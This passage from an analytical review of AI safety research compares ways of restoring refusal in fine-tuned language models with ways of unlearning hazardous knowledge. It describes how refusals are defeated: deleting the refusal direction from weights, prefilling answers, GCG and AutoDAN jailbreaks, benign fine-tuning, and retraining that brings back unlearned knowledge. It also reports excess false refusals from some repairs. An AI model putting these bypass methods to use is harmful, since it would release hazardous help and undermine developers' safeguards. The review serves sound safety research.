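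The harm score depends on the examples used to compute the two means, and it works best on requests that resemble them. When the researchers used it to classify texts from an OpenAI moderation benchmark, the Qwen2 version caught only 20% to 51% of unsafe texts, depending on the category. Adding examples from the relevant category raised this to between 83% and 95%. The finding that recognition survived fine-tuning therefore applies to fairly familiar kinds of harmful request.

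The fact that a repaired model still recognizes harmful content does not by itself show that it still has the knowledge to produce it. The models that Orgad and colleagues altered could still recognize such content after losing most of their ability to answer, and repair could in principle have the same effect.

The better evidence for surviving knowledge is that the fine-tuned models answered. Zhao and colleagues made their training data by subtracting the refusal direction from the original models and recording the harmful answers they then gave. Because the models had written these answers themselves, training on them could make the models more willing to comply but could hardly teach them new facts. The count of acceptances doesn't show how good the fine-tuned models' answers were, because it included any response without a stock refusal phrase, even an inaccurate or useless one.

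### Where the link breaks

Guo and colleagues studied fine-tuning on harmless data, which is a cleaner test of the argument because the new examples contain no harmful knowledge. They used three versions each of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: as released, after extra safety training on 256 examples, and after extra safety training on about 10,000. They fine-tuned all the weights of each version on 100 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. The table gives the ASR, as judged by GPT-4o mini, and the MMLU score before and after this fine-tuning.

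| Model version | ASR before | ASR after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, as released | 6.20% | 75.40% | 68.64% | 55.01% |
| Llama-3.1, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.70% | 66.47% | 52.46% |
| Llama-3.1, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.60% | 63.08% | 47.20% |
| Qwen2.5, as released | 7.27% | 63.60% | 74.25% | 69.69% |
| Qwen2.5, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.40% | 73.97% | 70.91% |
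| Qwen2.5, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.50% | 73.71% | 68.66% |

Even when the researchers chose the 100 examples whose training updates conflicted least with safety, the ASR of every Llama version rose above 50%, so a few examples with unusually strong conflicts did not cause the collapse.

To see what had changed inside the model, they applied the logit lens to the Llama version with 10,000 safety examples. This technique converts the residual stream after each layer into next-token scores, as though that layer were the last. For each harmful prompt and layer, they calculated the refusal margin, which is the highest score of any token on a list of refusal words minus the highest score of any token on a list of compliance words.

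Before the benign fine-tuning, the average margin became positive near the output, meaning that refusal scored higher than compliance. Afterwards, the refusal scores still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance scores rose earlier and went higher, so the margin never became positive. This fits what Zhao and colleagues saw after harmful fine-tuning, where the model still produced a refusal signal but something else outweighed it.

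Guo and colleagues then tried to locate the cause of the lost refusal by activation patching, which copies activations from one model's run into another's. While the fine-tuned model processed a harmful prompt, they replaced its residual stream at one layer, at the position where the answer begins, with the stream from the model before fine-tuning. Replacing it after the final layer restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. They conclude that the final layer's computation is the main cause.

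The 96.9% can't support that conclusion. After the final layer $L$, only one calculation remains:

$$z_L = W_U\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_L)$$

RMSNorm rescales the vector $h_L$, and the matrix $W_U$ turns the result into the token scores $z_L$. If fine-tuning had left this calculation unchanged, inserting the earlier model's $h_L$ would have reproduced that model's scores exactly and restored 100% of the margin, wherever in the network the damage had occurred. The missing 3.1% probably comes from small changes to the weights in this calculation.

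Patches at earlier layers are more informative because the later fine-tuned layers still process the patched activations. If those layers undo part of the patch's effect, they must be contributing to the change. The effect of patching grew with depth, which suggests a disruption in the later layers. But the researchers replaced the activations at only one position, so the later layers could still pick up signals favouring compliance from all the other positions.

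Guo and colleagues also measured how sensitive the probability of a refusal is to small changes in the weights. After the benign fine-tuning, this sensitivity had risen 11.2-fold in one matrix of the last layer, compared with about 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. They interpret this as damage to the route from recognition to refusal. However, they computed the sensitivity from gradients, and the gradient for a particular refusal tends to be small when the model already gives that refusal a high probability. Some of the rise may therefore be a result of the model no longer refusing, rather than the cause.

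In the medical Llama-2, Chhabra and colleagues traced a weakened refusal signal to layers before the one they repaired, so the damage may not always be in the same place. This doesn't undermine the argument, because damage to refusal at any depth is compatible with intact knowledge.

A greater difficulty for the argument is that fine-tuning affected general knowledge. The Llama versions lost 14 to 16 points on MMLU after only 100 examples. After 5,000, the released version scored 27.97%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. Some of this drop may be trouble with the exam format rather than lost knowledge, but harmful capability could well have declined too. The results would not necessarily show such a decline, because the judge labelled only whether responses were unsafe, and an unsafe response can also be wrong.

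The LoRA experiments separate refusal from knowledge much better. With this method, which takes less compute, 5,000 benign examples raised the ASR of the Llama version with 256 safety examples from 0% to 58.8%, while its MMLU score fell only from 66.47% to 64.53%. Refusal failed on most harmful requests, but general knowledge barely changed. LoRA also made small datasets much less dangerous. After 100 examples, the same version's ASR was 24.5%, and no Qwen version went above 4.5%.

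### How cheaply refusal returns

Repair took very little training, which suggests that fine-tuning had not destroyed what the models use to refuse. In both model families, Guo and colleagues needed only 10 safety examples to bring the attack success rate (ASR) back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. The Llama version fine-tuned with LoRA scored 65.59% on MMLU after this repair, about a point higher than before it, so the repair does not seem to have worked by making the model generally less knowledgeable.

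The researchers also obtained a partial recovery without training, by prefilling the start of the answer with a refusal, such as "I'm sorry", and letting the model continue. After the 100 benign examples, this cut the ASR from 85.70% to 34.85% in the Llama version with 256 safety examples, and from 59.60% to 2.12% in the version with 10,000. They reason that a fixed opening adds no knowledge about safety, so the model must have kept the safety knowledge it already had.

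There is a simpler explanation for part of this. In ordinary English, a reply that begins with an apology usually goes on to decline, and a language model could continue that pattern without representing the request as harmful. A model that only followed the pattern would also decline harmless requests, but the paper doesn't include that comparison. The same opening worked far better in the version that had received more safety training, which is evidence that some effect of that training remained. That effect could still be a habit of completing refusals rather than recognition of harm.

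*Safety at One Shot* reduced the repair to a single example, which paired a question about bypassing security checks with a two-sentence refusal. The model trained on this example ten times. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for three models that had first been fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples.

| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After one-example repair |
|---|---|---|---|
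| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

GPT-4.1 went from 96.4% to 0% in the same way, though with ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts. The repair also converged within ten passes on Llama-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so this is one result that extends beyond small models.

The effectiveness of the repair depends on the example used. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, a refusal of a general request reduced the attack success rate from 95.2% to 0%, but a refusal to write malware left it at 16.4%, and a refusal to give personal financial advice left it at 15.2%.

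The researchers explain the effect through the gradient, the change in the weights that training on an example produces. In Llama-3.1, just 20 directions accounted for 92% of the gradient from a safety example. These main directions also overlapped with those from the whole set of 256 safety examples, scoring between 0.85 and 0.94 out of 1 across four models. Training on one general refusal therefore changes the weights in nearly the same way as training on 256 refusals on many subjects. Like the shared refusal direction, such a general change is poorly suited to deleting particular facts.

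The repair does not return the model exactly to its earlier state, though. All three models in the table ended with a lower ASR than they started with, and the wording of the refusals changed as well. In the Llama transcript, the original model explained that the request was illegal and dangerous. The repaired model declined in two short sentences and ended by telling the user to follow safety guidelines, which is almost a copy of the ending in its one training example. The repair may have taught the model a new way to refuse instead of reviving the old one. That would still leave the harmful knowledge in place, but "restored link" would be a less accurate description of the repair.

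The fact that refusal returns quickly doesn't establish that repair merely switches it back on, for two reasons. First, the speed mainly shows that the means of refusing survived fine-tuning, and it is weaker evidence about whether harmful knowledge survived the repair. Second, a small change to a model can have a large effect. Orgad and colleagues suppressed harmful answers by removing only a tiny share of the weights, and a short round of safety training could conceivably alter some of the same weights.

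The collapse under benign fine-tuning is stronger evidence for this view than the recovery is, because it showed that the original models had harmful capability even while they refused. A repaired model refuses in much the same way, so a natural guess is that it still has much the same capability. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning the repaired models on benign data again and grading the new answers for accuracy. Neither Guo and colleagues nor *Safety at One Shot* reports such a test, and neither team prefilled a repaired model with a compliant opening, as other researchers have done with other repairs.

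### A demonstration on a harmless subject

Testing whether a model could answer a question it refuses is easier when the subject is harmless and the correct answer is public. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues gave 26 models 864 questions from opinion surveys and compared the models' answers with those of people in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. They focused mainly on 29 questions about subjects that models often refuse to discuss, such as domestic violence and religious tolerance.

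When a model refused, the researchers took its scores for the first token of the response, kept only the tokens that were valid answers on the survey's scale, and calculated the average answer $\hat{y}$ that these scores implied. They measured accuracy against the average human answer $y$:

$$1 - \frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}$$

where $y_{\max}$ and $y_{\min}$ are the ends of the scale. On the sensitive questions, the withheld answers had an average accuracy of 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers that models gave freely. The refusals evidently did not reflect ignorance. The advantage of the withheld answers is small, however, and it disappeared when the researchers widened the set to 222 questions. Readings for single questions also shifted when they relabelled the options, so only the averages mean much.

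Models do not always have an accurate answer to withhold. Zahraei and colleagues classed 11 of the 29 questions as suppression, meaning that models often refused but were accurate when they answered. On 9 others, mostly about gender equality, the models answered readily and were wrong.

The researchers then added a multiple $\alpha$ of the refusal direction to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and counted refusals among 20 responses at each value of $\alpha$.

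| Strength $\alpha$ | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals out of 20 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 14 | 20 |

With enough of the refusal direction added, the model refused all 20 items, including 17 it had answered without steering. This closely resembles a steering repair, and, as with Gemma and the benefits of yoga, there is no reason to think the model had forgotten its answers. The evidence that steering can release withheld answers is much weaker. The unsteered model refused only 3 of the 20 items, and at a strength of −1.0, 11 of the 20 responses were incoherent by the researchers' measure.

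A second experiment tested another open model, Tulu-3-8B, on pairs of countries where it answered a question about one country but refused the same question about the other. Copying activations from the answered case into the refused case turned the refusal into an answer in 42 of 48 pairs. Copying in the opposite direction produced a refusal in only 7. The 48 pairs came from just 8 questions, so they are far from independent. The copied activations might also have carried over the answer about the first country, in which case the model would have stopped refusing without revealing anything it had encoded about the second.

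The refusals may also have been unusually easy to remove. Removing the refusal direction at the most effective layer of Tulu eliminated every refusal in a test of 20 items, but removing random directions eliminated about 88% of them. In Llama, removing the refusal direction had no significantly different effect from removing random ones. A random direction should carry very little of a model's refusal signal, so these results suggest that almost any disturbance could stop the model refusing this kind of question. Refusals of plainly dangerous requests may be harder to remove.

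The answers also differ in complexity. A survey response is one number on a short scale, which the researchers could read from the scores for a single token, whereas harmful help with a technical task might require dozens of correct steps in the right order. A repair could leave a model with every relevant fact but make it worse at combining them, and an experiment with one-token answers would not detect that loss.

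## The view that restored refusal is the right goal

On this view, a safety repair can succeed even if harmful capability survives it, because its purpose is to undo damage. For example, a bank whose model refuses less after fine-tuning wants to restore the refusals without losing the financial training. It did not ask for the model to know less about crime than it did before fine-tuning.

### The original model as the benchmark

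*HyperSafe* explicitly aims to recover the original model's safety behaviour without retraining, changing the weights or making the model worse at its new task. This implies testing whether the repaired model refuses harmful requests as reliably as the original did and does its new task as well as the fine-tuned model did. The test doesn't check whether harmful capability has been removed, because the original model had that capability too.

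The test requires measuring the original, fine-tuned and repaired models in the same way. Chhabra and colleagues report attack success rates only for the last two. SPECTRA clearly made the finance version of Gemma refuse more, but we can't tell from their results whether the repaired model refuses as reliably as the original Gemma.

The benchmark also falls short when fine-tuning adds dangerous knowledge. Suppose medical training teaches a model more about poisons, and a repair then restores the original refusal rate. An attacker who gets past the refusal will receive a better answer than the original model could have given. Matching the original's refusals restores its level of risk only if fine-tuning taught the model little that an attacker could use. This is more likely to be true of a model trained to sort bank transactions than of one trained in medicine or computer security.

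### Knowledge with two uses

Leaving knowledge in place also has a benefit, because some of it is dual-use, meaning that it can be used to help or to harm. A doctor treating an overdose needs to know how much of a drug damages the liver and how soon the symptoms appear, and a poisoner would want the same facts. A security analyst has to understand how malware spreads to stop it. Refusal applies to requests, so a model could in principle answer the doctor and decline the poisoner. Unlearning would take the facts away from both, and a medical model that knows nothing about overdoses may not be useful.

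This argument works only if the repaired model keeps its specialist knowledge and does not start refusing specialists. SPECTRA preserved knowledge well. Chhabra and colleagues tested two medical models on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, and MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. All four scores were the same before and after the repair: 77.5% and 41.7% for the medical Llama-2, and 95.5% and 52.5% for the medical Gemma-2. Some scores for the law and finance models rose and others fell, by 1.0 to 3.3 points.

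Multiple-choice questions can miss a new tendency to refuse, though, because researchers often score them by checking which option the model rates as most probable. A model could do well on the exam and still decline to write an answer for a doctor. Chhabra and colleagues measured false refusals separately by giving each model 1,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca before and after the repair and having another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge the responses. They did the same for five other methods, including activation addition, which is plain steering, and CAST, a version meant to steer only on certain prompts. Steer2Edit, also tested, turns steering into edits of model components, and SafeMERGE merges selected layers with those of another model.

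| Method | Average rise in false refusals (percentage points) | Range over five models |
|---|---|---|
| SPECTRA | 0.2 | −0.8 to 1.3 |
| ROSI | 7.5 | 5.7 to 9.5 |
| SafeMERGE | 15.0 | 11.2 to 19.1 |
| Steer2Edit | 20.1 | 17.4 to 22.5 |
| CAST | 61.9 | 55.8 to 65.9 |
| Activation addition | 94.0 | 88.9 to 98.5 |

The result for SPECTRA is impressive, but the comparison with the other methods is harder to trust. Chhabra and colleagues give no attack success rates for them, so some may have steered the models towards refusal much more strongly than necessary. The figure for CAST is especially odd, since CAST is designed to leave harmless prompts alone. Its settings may not have suited these models.

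Alpaca is also an easy test. Its instructions are mostly everyday requests that nobody would mistake for dangerous ones, and the researchers took the harmless examples that define the refusal direction from the same collection. The doctor's question about overdoses, by contrast, resembles a harmful request. There is good evidence that SPECTRA preserves medical knowledge, but the evidence that doctors could still get at that knowledge covers only requests that look harmless.

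SPECTRA had some side effects too. The finance version of Gemma, which had the largest safety gains, also had the largest rise in false refusals, 1.3 points. Its score on BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions about short passages, fell from 91% to 86%.

### A repair that leaves the weights alone

*HyperSafe*, from July 2026, is the clearest case of a repair that does not try to remove the harmful capability. It leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged and runs a small side network beside it, which gives every prompt a score $\lambda$ between 0 (safe) and 1 (harmful). If the score is above 0.5, the system returns a refusal. Otherwise the fine-tuned model answers as it would without the side network.

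The side network bases its score on the fine-tuned model's own activations. It has 12 layers, and the input to layer $k$ is

$$h_k^{\text{in}} = \mu_k\, W^{\text{down}}\, h_{\phi(k)}^{\text{back}} + (1-\mu_k)\, h_{k-1}^{\text{side}}$$

Here $h_{\phi(k)}^{\text{back}}$ is the activation vector from a matching layer of the fine-tuned model, and $W^{\text{down}}$ compresses it to a quarter of its size. The vector $h_{k-1}^{\text{side}}$ comes from the previous side layer, and $\mu_k$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how the compressed vector and the side vector are mixed. Information flows only from the main model into the side network, so the repair can't disturb the main model's knowledge.

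Because training a separate side network for every fine-tuned model would be slow, the researchers trained a hypernetwork, a network that produces the side network's weights. Its input is the fine-tuned model's average activations at each layer over 50 prompts from that model's subject area. They trained the hypernetwork on models fine-tuned on 18 datasets and tested it on models fine-tuned on four others. They did this three times with different held-out datasets, which gave 12 test models for each of two model families.

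The table shows averages over those 12 models. BeaverTails and HEx-PHI are collections of harmful prompts. The side networks had trained on other BeaverTails prompts but on none from HEx-PHI.

| | Original | Fine-tuned | With side network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, task accuracy | 47.7% | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, harmful responses (BeaverTails) | 4.0% | 22.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, harmful responses (HEx-PHI) | 4.0% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
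| Qwen2-7B, task accuracy | 53.4% | 73.0% | 72.8% |
| Qwen2-7B, harmful responses (BeaverTails) | 3.6% | 19.2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2-7B, harmful responses (HEx-PHI) | 4.7% | 30.8% | 0.1% |

The repair succeeds on ordinary harmful prompts by its builders' own test. It brings the harmful-response rate below the original model's rate of about 4%, so the side network must be stricter than the original model.

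A stricter standard could also block harmless prompts. Any prompt that the side network lets through goes to the unmodified model, so a fall in task accuracy should come almost entirely from harmless prompts that it blocked. The average fall is small, but it is uneven. On AG News, where the task is to sort news articles by topic, the accuracy of the fine-tuned Llama dropped from 94.1% to 90.6%. The side network apparently blocked about one article in thirty that the model would have sorted correctly. (News is full of wars and crimes, which may be the reason.)

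A model can have this problem and still have a low harmful-response rate. When the researchers left out the part of the hypernetwork's training that taught it to let harmless prompts through, average accuracy on four tasks fell from 61.6% to 48.9%, while the harmful-response rate improved slightly, from 0.1% to 0.0%. *HyperSafe* doesn't test harmless requests that sound dangerous, so, as with SPECTRA, it's unclear how the doctor would fare.

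The researchers also ran the one-example repair from *Safety at One Shot* on the same models, and it reduced Llama's average task accuracy from 69.3% to 54.0%. On ARC, a set of school science questions, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 18.8%. Most ARC questions have four options, so a model that had lost its knowledge of science should still score about 25% by guessing. The repaired model more likely refused the questions or answered them in the wrong form. Builders of repairs want to avoid this kind of damage, which would be easy to mistake for lost knowledge.

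### What an attacker can reach

How much the surviving capability matters depends on who can access it. If a model was repaired with a side network or steering, anyone who has the weights can easily run it without the repair. An attacker can also delete the refusal direction from the weights, an attack that Chhabra and colleagues say inspired SPECTRA. Restored refusal therefore offers little protection against a capable attacker who has the weights.

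A customer of a hosted model can only send it text, and the provider decides what kinds of text to accept. Prefilling, for example, works only if the provider's interface allows it. In Anthropic's current documentation, *Prompting best practices* states that the company's models from Claude 4.6 onwards reject requests that end with a prefilled answer, while earlier models still accept them. Anthropic says newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefilling unnecessary. But it lists getting around unnecessary refusals as a common use, so customers were already using prefilling to change whether the model refused.

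Other providers still offer prefilling. DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* explains how to supply the opening of an answer through the company's hosted service, and Huawei Cloud (2026), in documentation updated in August, describes the same option for models it hosts. Mistral AI's *Prefix Use Cases*, an undated guide whose example uses an older model, even presents prefixes as a defence against jailbreaks. An operator can start every answer with the same text to keep the model in its intended role, but this works only if customers can't replace that text. Whether prefilling threatens a hosted model therefore depends on the provider.

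Providers can also add monitoring. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, Fable 5.1 runs with safety classifiers that can decline a request, and customers must normally allow 30 days of data retention, which would let the company review suspicious use. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, hosts the earlier Fable 5 and tells customers that the system may block a request before the model starts or cut off an answer partway through. Cutting off an answer could stop harmful help that a check on the prompt had missed. But AWS also warns that refusal rates are "materially higher" than on previous Claude models, so this protection probably inconveniences legitimate users.

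Anthropic's arrangement for its two models follows the logic of the dual-use argument. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the same capabilities, but offers Mythos 5.1 only to customers it has approved, while Fable 5.1 needs no approval. A model has only the text of a request, so it can't easily tell a doctor from a poisoner who claims to be one. A provider can check who its customers are, and so can give some of them access to knowledge that it withholds from others, as long as training hasn't removed that knowledge.

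A bank that runs its own repaired copy of Gemma is in a similar position to these providers, even though Gemma is an open model. Its customers see only a chat window, and the bank can refuse prefilled answers and monitor conversations. Removing the harmful knowledge from the bank's copy would also do little to stop a determined attacker, who could download the original Gemma and disable its refusals. This is a strong argument for settling for restored refusal, as long as the fine-tuning added no dangerous knowledge of its own. The argument doesn't apply to the developer who first releases the open weights, because attackers don't yet have an original to download.

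### Restoring the original's weaknesses

The main objection is that a repair which matches the original model also restores its faults. The original Llama-3 gave harmful responses to 4% of the prompts in two of the collections. Its safety training may also have been shallow, affecting mainly the first few tokens of an answer, in which case a perfect restoration would be shallow too.

Developers of repair methods can reply that these faults belong to the original safety training, so a repair has not failed if it leaves them in place. *HyperSafe* takes roughly this position. It describes existing safety training as shallow and presents its method as a way to recover safety after fine-tuning rather than as a new way to train models to be safe.

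The reply is fair about responsibility, but it doesn't settle whether the repaired model is safe enough for the bank to use. It also covers only weaknesses that the original model had, and a repair can introduce new ones. Suppose an attacker words a harmful request so that the side network scores it below 0.5. The request then goes to the fine-tuned model, which has lost much of its own tendency to refuse, whereas the original model might have declined it.

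Prefilling could have the opposite effect. If the side network reads only the prompt, a forced opening to the answer won't change its score, and the repaired system might resist an attack that the original could not. *HyperSafe* tests neither jailbreaks nor prefilled answers, so both possibilities remain open. Researchers would have to run the same attacks on the original model before saying that a repaired model's weaknesses are merely inherited.

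## The view that harmful knowledge must be removed

A model can give harmful help only if its refusal fails and it then produces an accurate answer. In terms of probability,

$$P(\text{harmful help}) = P(\text{refusal fails}) \times P(\text{accurate answer} \mid \text{refusal fails})$$

Restoring refusal makes a failure less likely, but people who want harmful knowledge removed doubt that this is enough, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had a 1% chance of getting past the refusal and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts would be about 95%. Refusal can also fail without an attacker, as it did when Guo and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100 harmless examples. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue for unlearning because even a jailbroken model can't supply hazardous knowledge that it lacks.

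### Answers, knowledge and the skill of combining facts

A developer who wants to remove harmful capability could train the model not to produce particular harmful answers. This is the easiest option, but it may leave the facts available to anyone who words the question differently. Removing the model's knowledge of the whole topic would prevent this.

Knowledge is only part of the capability. Li and colleagues note that a model may hold hazardous facts and still be unable to combine them into the steps needed to make a weapon. A model may also lack the facts but be able to use them once they are supplied, as the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained could do when a prompt contained hazardous biology. The skill of combining facts is probably the hardest part to remove, because a model uses the same skill to plan a legitimate experiment or debug a program. Current unlearning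 methods mostly target the facts instead. A cyberweapon, for example, needs a payload, a trigger and a means of infection, so removing knowledge of those components should make the weapon harder to build.

### Constrained Knowledge Unlearning

Constrained Knowledge Unlearning (CKU) trains a model away from harmful answers while protecting the weights that seem most useful for other purposes. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning*, work on the MLP layers, where earlier research suggests that transformers store much of their knowledge. They give each weight in a matrix $W$ a score:

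$$I(W, x) = |W \odot \nabla_W \mathcal{L}(x)|$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the model's loss on an example $x$, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. The researchers average it over the everyday instructions in Alpaca and lock the highest-scoring 80% by setting their gradients to zero during training. (They call the locked units "neurons", although the formula scores individual weights.)

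The remaining weights train on 520 harmful requests from a collection called AdvBench, paired with harmful answers from an uncensored model. Ordinary training would make these answers more likely. CKU reverses the direction, a technique called gradient ascent, and minimises

$$L = \max(0,\ \lambda + \mathcal{L}_f)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_f$ is the log-probability of the harmful answers. Once $\mathcal{L}_f$ falls to $-\lambda$, the loss is zero and training stops, which limits the damage to the rest of the model.

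The researchers set $\lambda$ to 1.5, which seems a very mild threshold. Their formula sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, but a long answer would then meet the stopping condition before training began. An average per token makes more sense and would explain why values of $\lambda$ below 1 had no effect. On that reading, training stops when a typical token of the harmful answer still has a probability of $e^{-1.5}$, or about 22%, which is far from making the model unable to give the answer.

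CKU nonetheless reduced the success of several jailbreaks. AIM is a role-play prompt, GCG adds a computer-optimised string to the request, and AutoDAN evolves jailbreak prompts automatically. The sampling attack changes only how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities.

| Attack success rate | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before | After CKU | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before | After CKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
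| AIM | 3.27% | 0.19% | 3.08% | 0.00% |
| GCG | 11.54% | 4.23% | 9.04% | 2.69% |
| AutoDAN | 20.77% | 6.54% | 18.65% | 5.96% |
| Sampling, with system prompt | 19% | 7% | 17% | 6% |
| Sampling, without system prompt | 92% | 71% | 91% | 69% |

The average score on five general benchmarks barely changed, from 57.54 to 57.51 for Llama-2 and from 61.24 to 61.18 for Llama-3. The first three rows use AdvBench requests, which CKU had trained on. On similar requests outside the training data, AutoDAN's success rate against Llama-2 fell less steeply, from 27.10% to 12.71%.

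These results are weak evidence of lost knowledge, because the researchers counted an attack as successful whenever the response contained no refusal phrase. If a model had forgotten the facts and gave useless instructions, that would also count as a success, so the lower rate mainly reflects more frequent refusals. RSFT, a fine-tuning defence not aimed at unlearning, did better than CKU against GCG on AdvBench, with attack success rates of 2.31% for Llama-2 and 1.92% for Llama-3.

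Li and colleagues suggest that the remaining successful attacks draw on harmful content in the knowledge that CKU retains. This is plausible, since a weight that helps with everyday instructions may also help with harmful ones. Li and colleagues did not directly test the models for hazardous knowledge or retrain them to see whether it returned.

### WMDP and Representation Misdirection for Unlearning

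A direct test of knowledge needs questions with correct answers. The 2024 Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) contains four-option questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. It omits the most sensitive information and covers closely related facts instead. Another 122 biology questions were withheld as too sensitive to publish. Models scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem a reasonable substitute for the withheld ones.

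The paper that introduced WMDP also presented an unlearning method under the name CUT. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) treats this as another name for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which later studies use widely. The method trains on hazardous texts $x_f$ and ordinary texts $x_r$. If $h(x)$ is the original model's activation at a chosen layer and $h'(x)$ is the activation of the model in training, the loss is, on average over the texts,

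$$\lVert h'(x_f) - t \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert h'(x_r) - h(x_r) \rVert^2$$

The first term pushes activations on hazardous text towards a target $t$, and the second keeps activations on ordinary text where they were. Training changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it.

The choice of target makes a large difference. CUT uses $t = h(x_f) + cv$, where $v$ is the difference between the activations for two prompts, one calling the model a novice at something like bioterrorism and the other calling it an expert. In the version of RMU that *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes, the target is $t = cu$, where $u$ is a random vector that stays the same for all hazardous texts. Suppose training reached its target exactly for two hazardous texts $x_1$ and $x_2$, with the same $v$ in the case of CUT. The difference between their activations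 would then be

$$h'(x_1) - h'(x_2) = \begin{cases} h(x_1) - h(x_2) & \text{for CUT} \\ 0 & \text{for RMU} \end{cases}$$

CUT's target shifts the activations for both texts equally, which preserves the difference between them, as steering does. RMU's target makes the activations identical, so later layers could no longer process the two texts differently. But even perfect training of this kind would leave most layers' weights, and any facts stored in them, unchanged.

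CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP score from 65.5% to 29.3% in biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% in computer security, where random guessing would give 25%. The 34-billion-parameter Yi model fell to 30.9% in biology and 29.2% in computer security. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the models' activations, recovered the answers only slightly better than chance. GCG also failed to break the unlearned Yi model in 2,500 optimisation steps, though it had broken the original in fewer than 50. That experiment used only one biology prompt and one computer-security prompt, and the unlearned model responded with gibberish.

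### The same activations with a different objective

Steering, SPECTRA and RMU all intervene on a model's internal representations, but their objectives determine whether they restore refusal or suppress knowledge. A refusal repair moves the activations for a harmful request in a direction that later layers already turn into a refusal. RMU moves them towards a random vector, which later layers have not learned to turn into anything useful. When *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random vector with one associated with truthfulness, the method still achieved unlearning, and the models also scored better on a test of truthful answers.

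Suppressing knowledge does not remove it. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirected Zephyr-7B's activations while it ran, without changing its weights. The model's WMDP computer-security score fell from 43.10% to 26.47%, close to the result with CUT, while its MMLU score fell by less than a point. As with steering, all the knowledge was still in the weights.

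Very low scores may be a sign of disruption rather than missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right, so someone who knew no biology could beat the unlearned Zephyr's 29.3%. CUT probably disrupts how the model handles these questions rather than returning it to the state it would have been in without the knowledge. The gibberish from Yi fits that explanation.

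### Evidence that unlearned knowledge returns

If unlearning only suppresses knowledge, this view has a serious problem, because an unlearned model would have the same hidden capability as a model with restored refusal. The evidence for this objection is strong. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) briefly retrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had been unlearned with different methods. Besides RMU, the methods included ELM, which trains a model towards output with less of the unwanted concept; NPO, which treats harmful text as a dispreferred answer; and TAR, which aims to resist retraining.

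| Method | WMDP biology score after unlearning | After retraining | Average training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 20.4% | 63.5% | 33 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 62.5% | 40 |
| NPO | 28.2% | 61.3% | 66 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 60.9% | 126 |

The retraining used WMDP questions, so part of the increase may come from practice on the test. The amount due to recovered knowledge depends on how quickly a model without that knowledge would have learned the same material, but a few dozen steps seem too few to teach much biology from scratch.

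The strength of the retraining also matters. At one fifth of the learning rate, TAR reached only 30.7% after 510 steps. Someone who tried only that setting might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a secret out of a small test model in four ways, and direct training brought it back within one to three steps. The unedited model needed two steps to reach the same level of confidence. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) also cites studies that recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge with harmless training data, or simply by quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision.

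Supporters of removal can reply that most users of a hosted model can't retrain it freely. Li and colleagues designed CUT mainly for that setting and say that it doesn't prevent relearning in open models. If a customer can only send text, suppression that works against every prompt may be enough. But supporters who make this reply can no longer claim that the knowledge is gone. A bank that fine-tunes an unlearned model might also bring the knowledge back by accident.

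Another reply is that better methods can resist retraining. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), three passes of relearning lowered NPO's forgetting score from 0.74 to 0.49, but the score stayed at 0.74 when the researchers combined NPO with their own method, BECON. The combined method's score still fell to 0.64 when they used 60 relearning examples.

However, a model can resist retraining without having its harmful knowledge removed. Rosati and colleagues' method, SpecDef, greatly enlarges some of the main directions in a weight matrix and inserts another matrix to cancel the effect. The model's outputs stay the same, so its knowledge does too, but training becomes much slower. They also proved that an attacker who understands this kind of defence can restore fast training by making the model somewhat larger.

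### Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure

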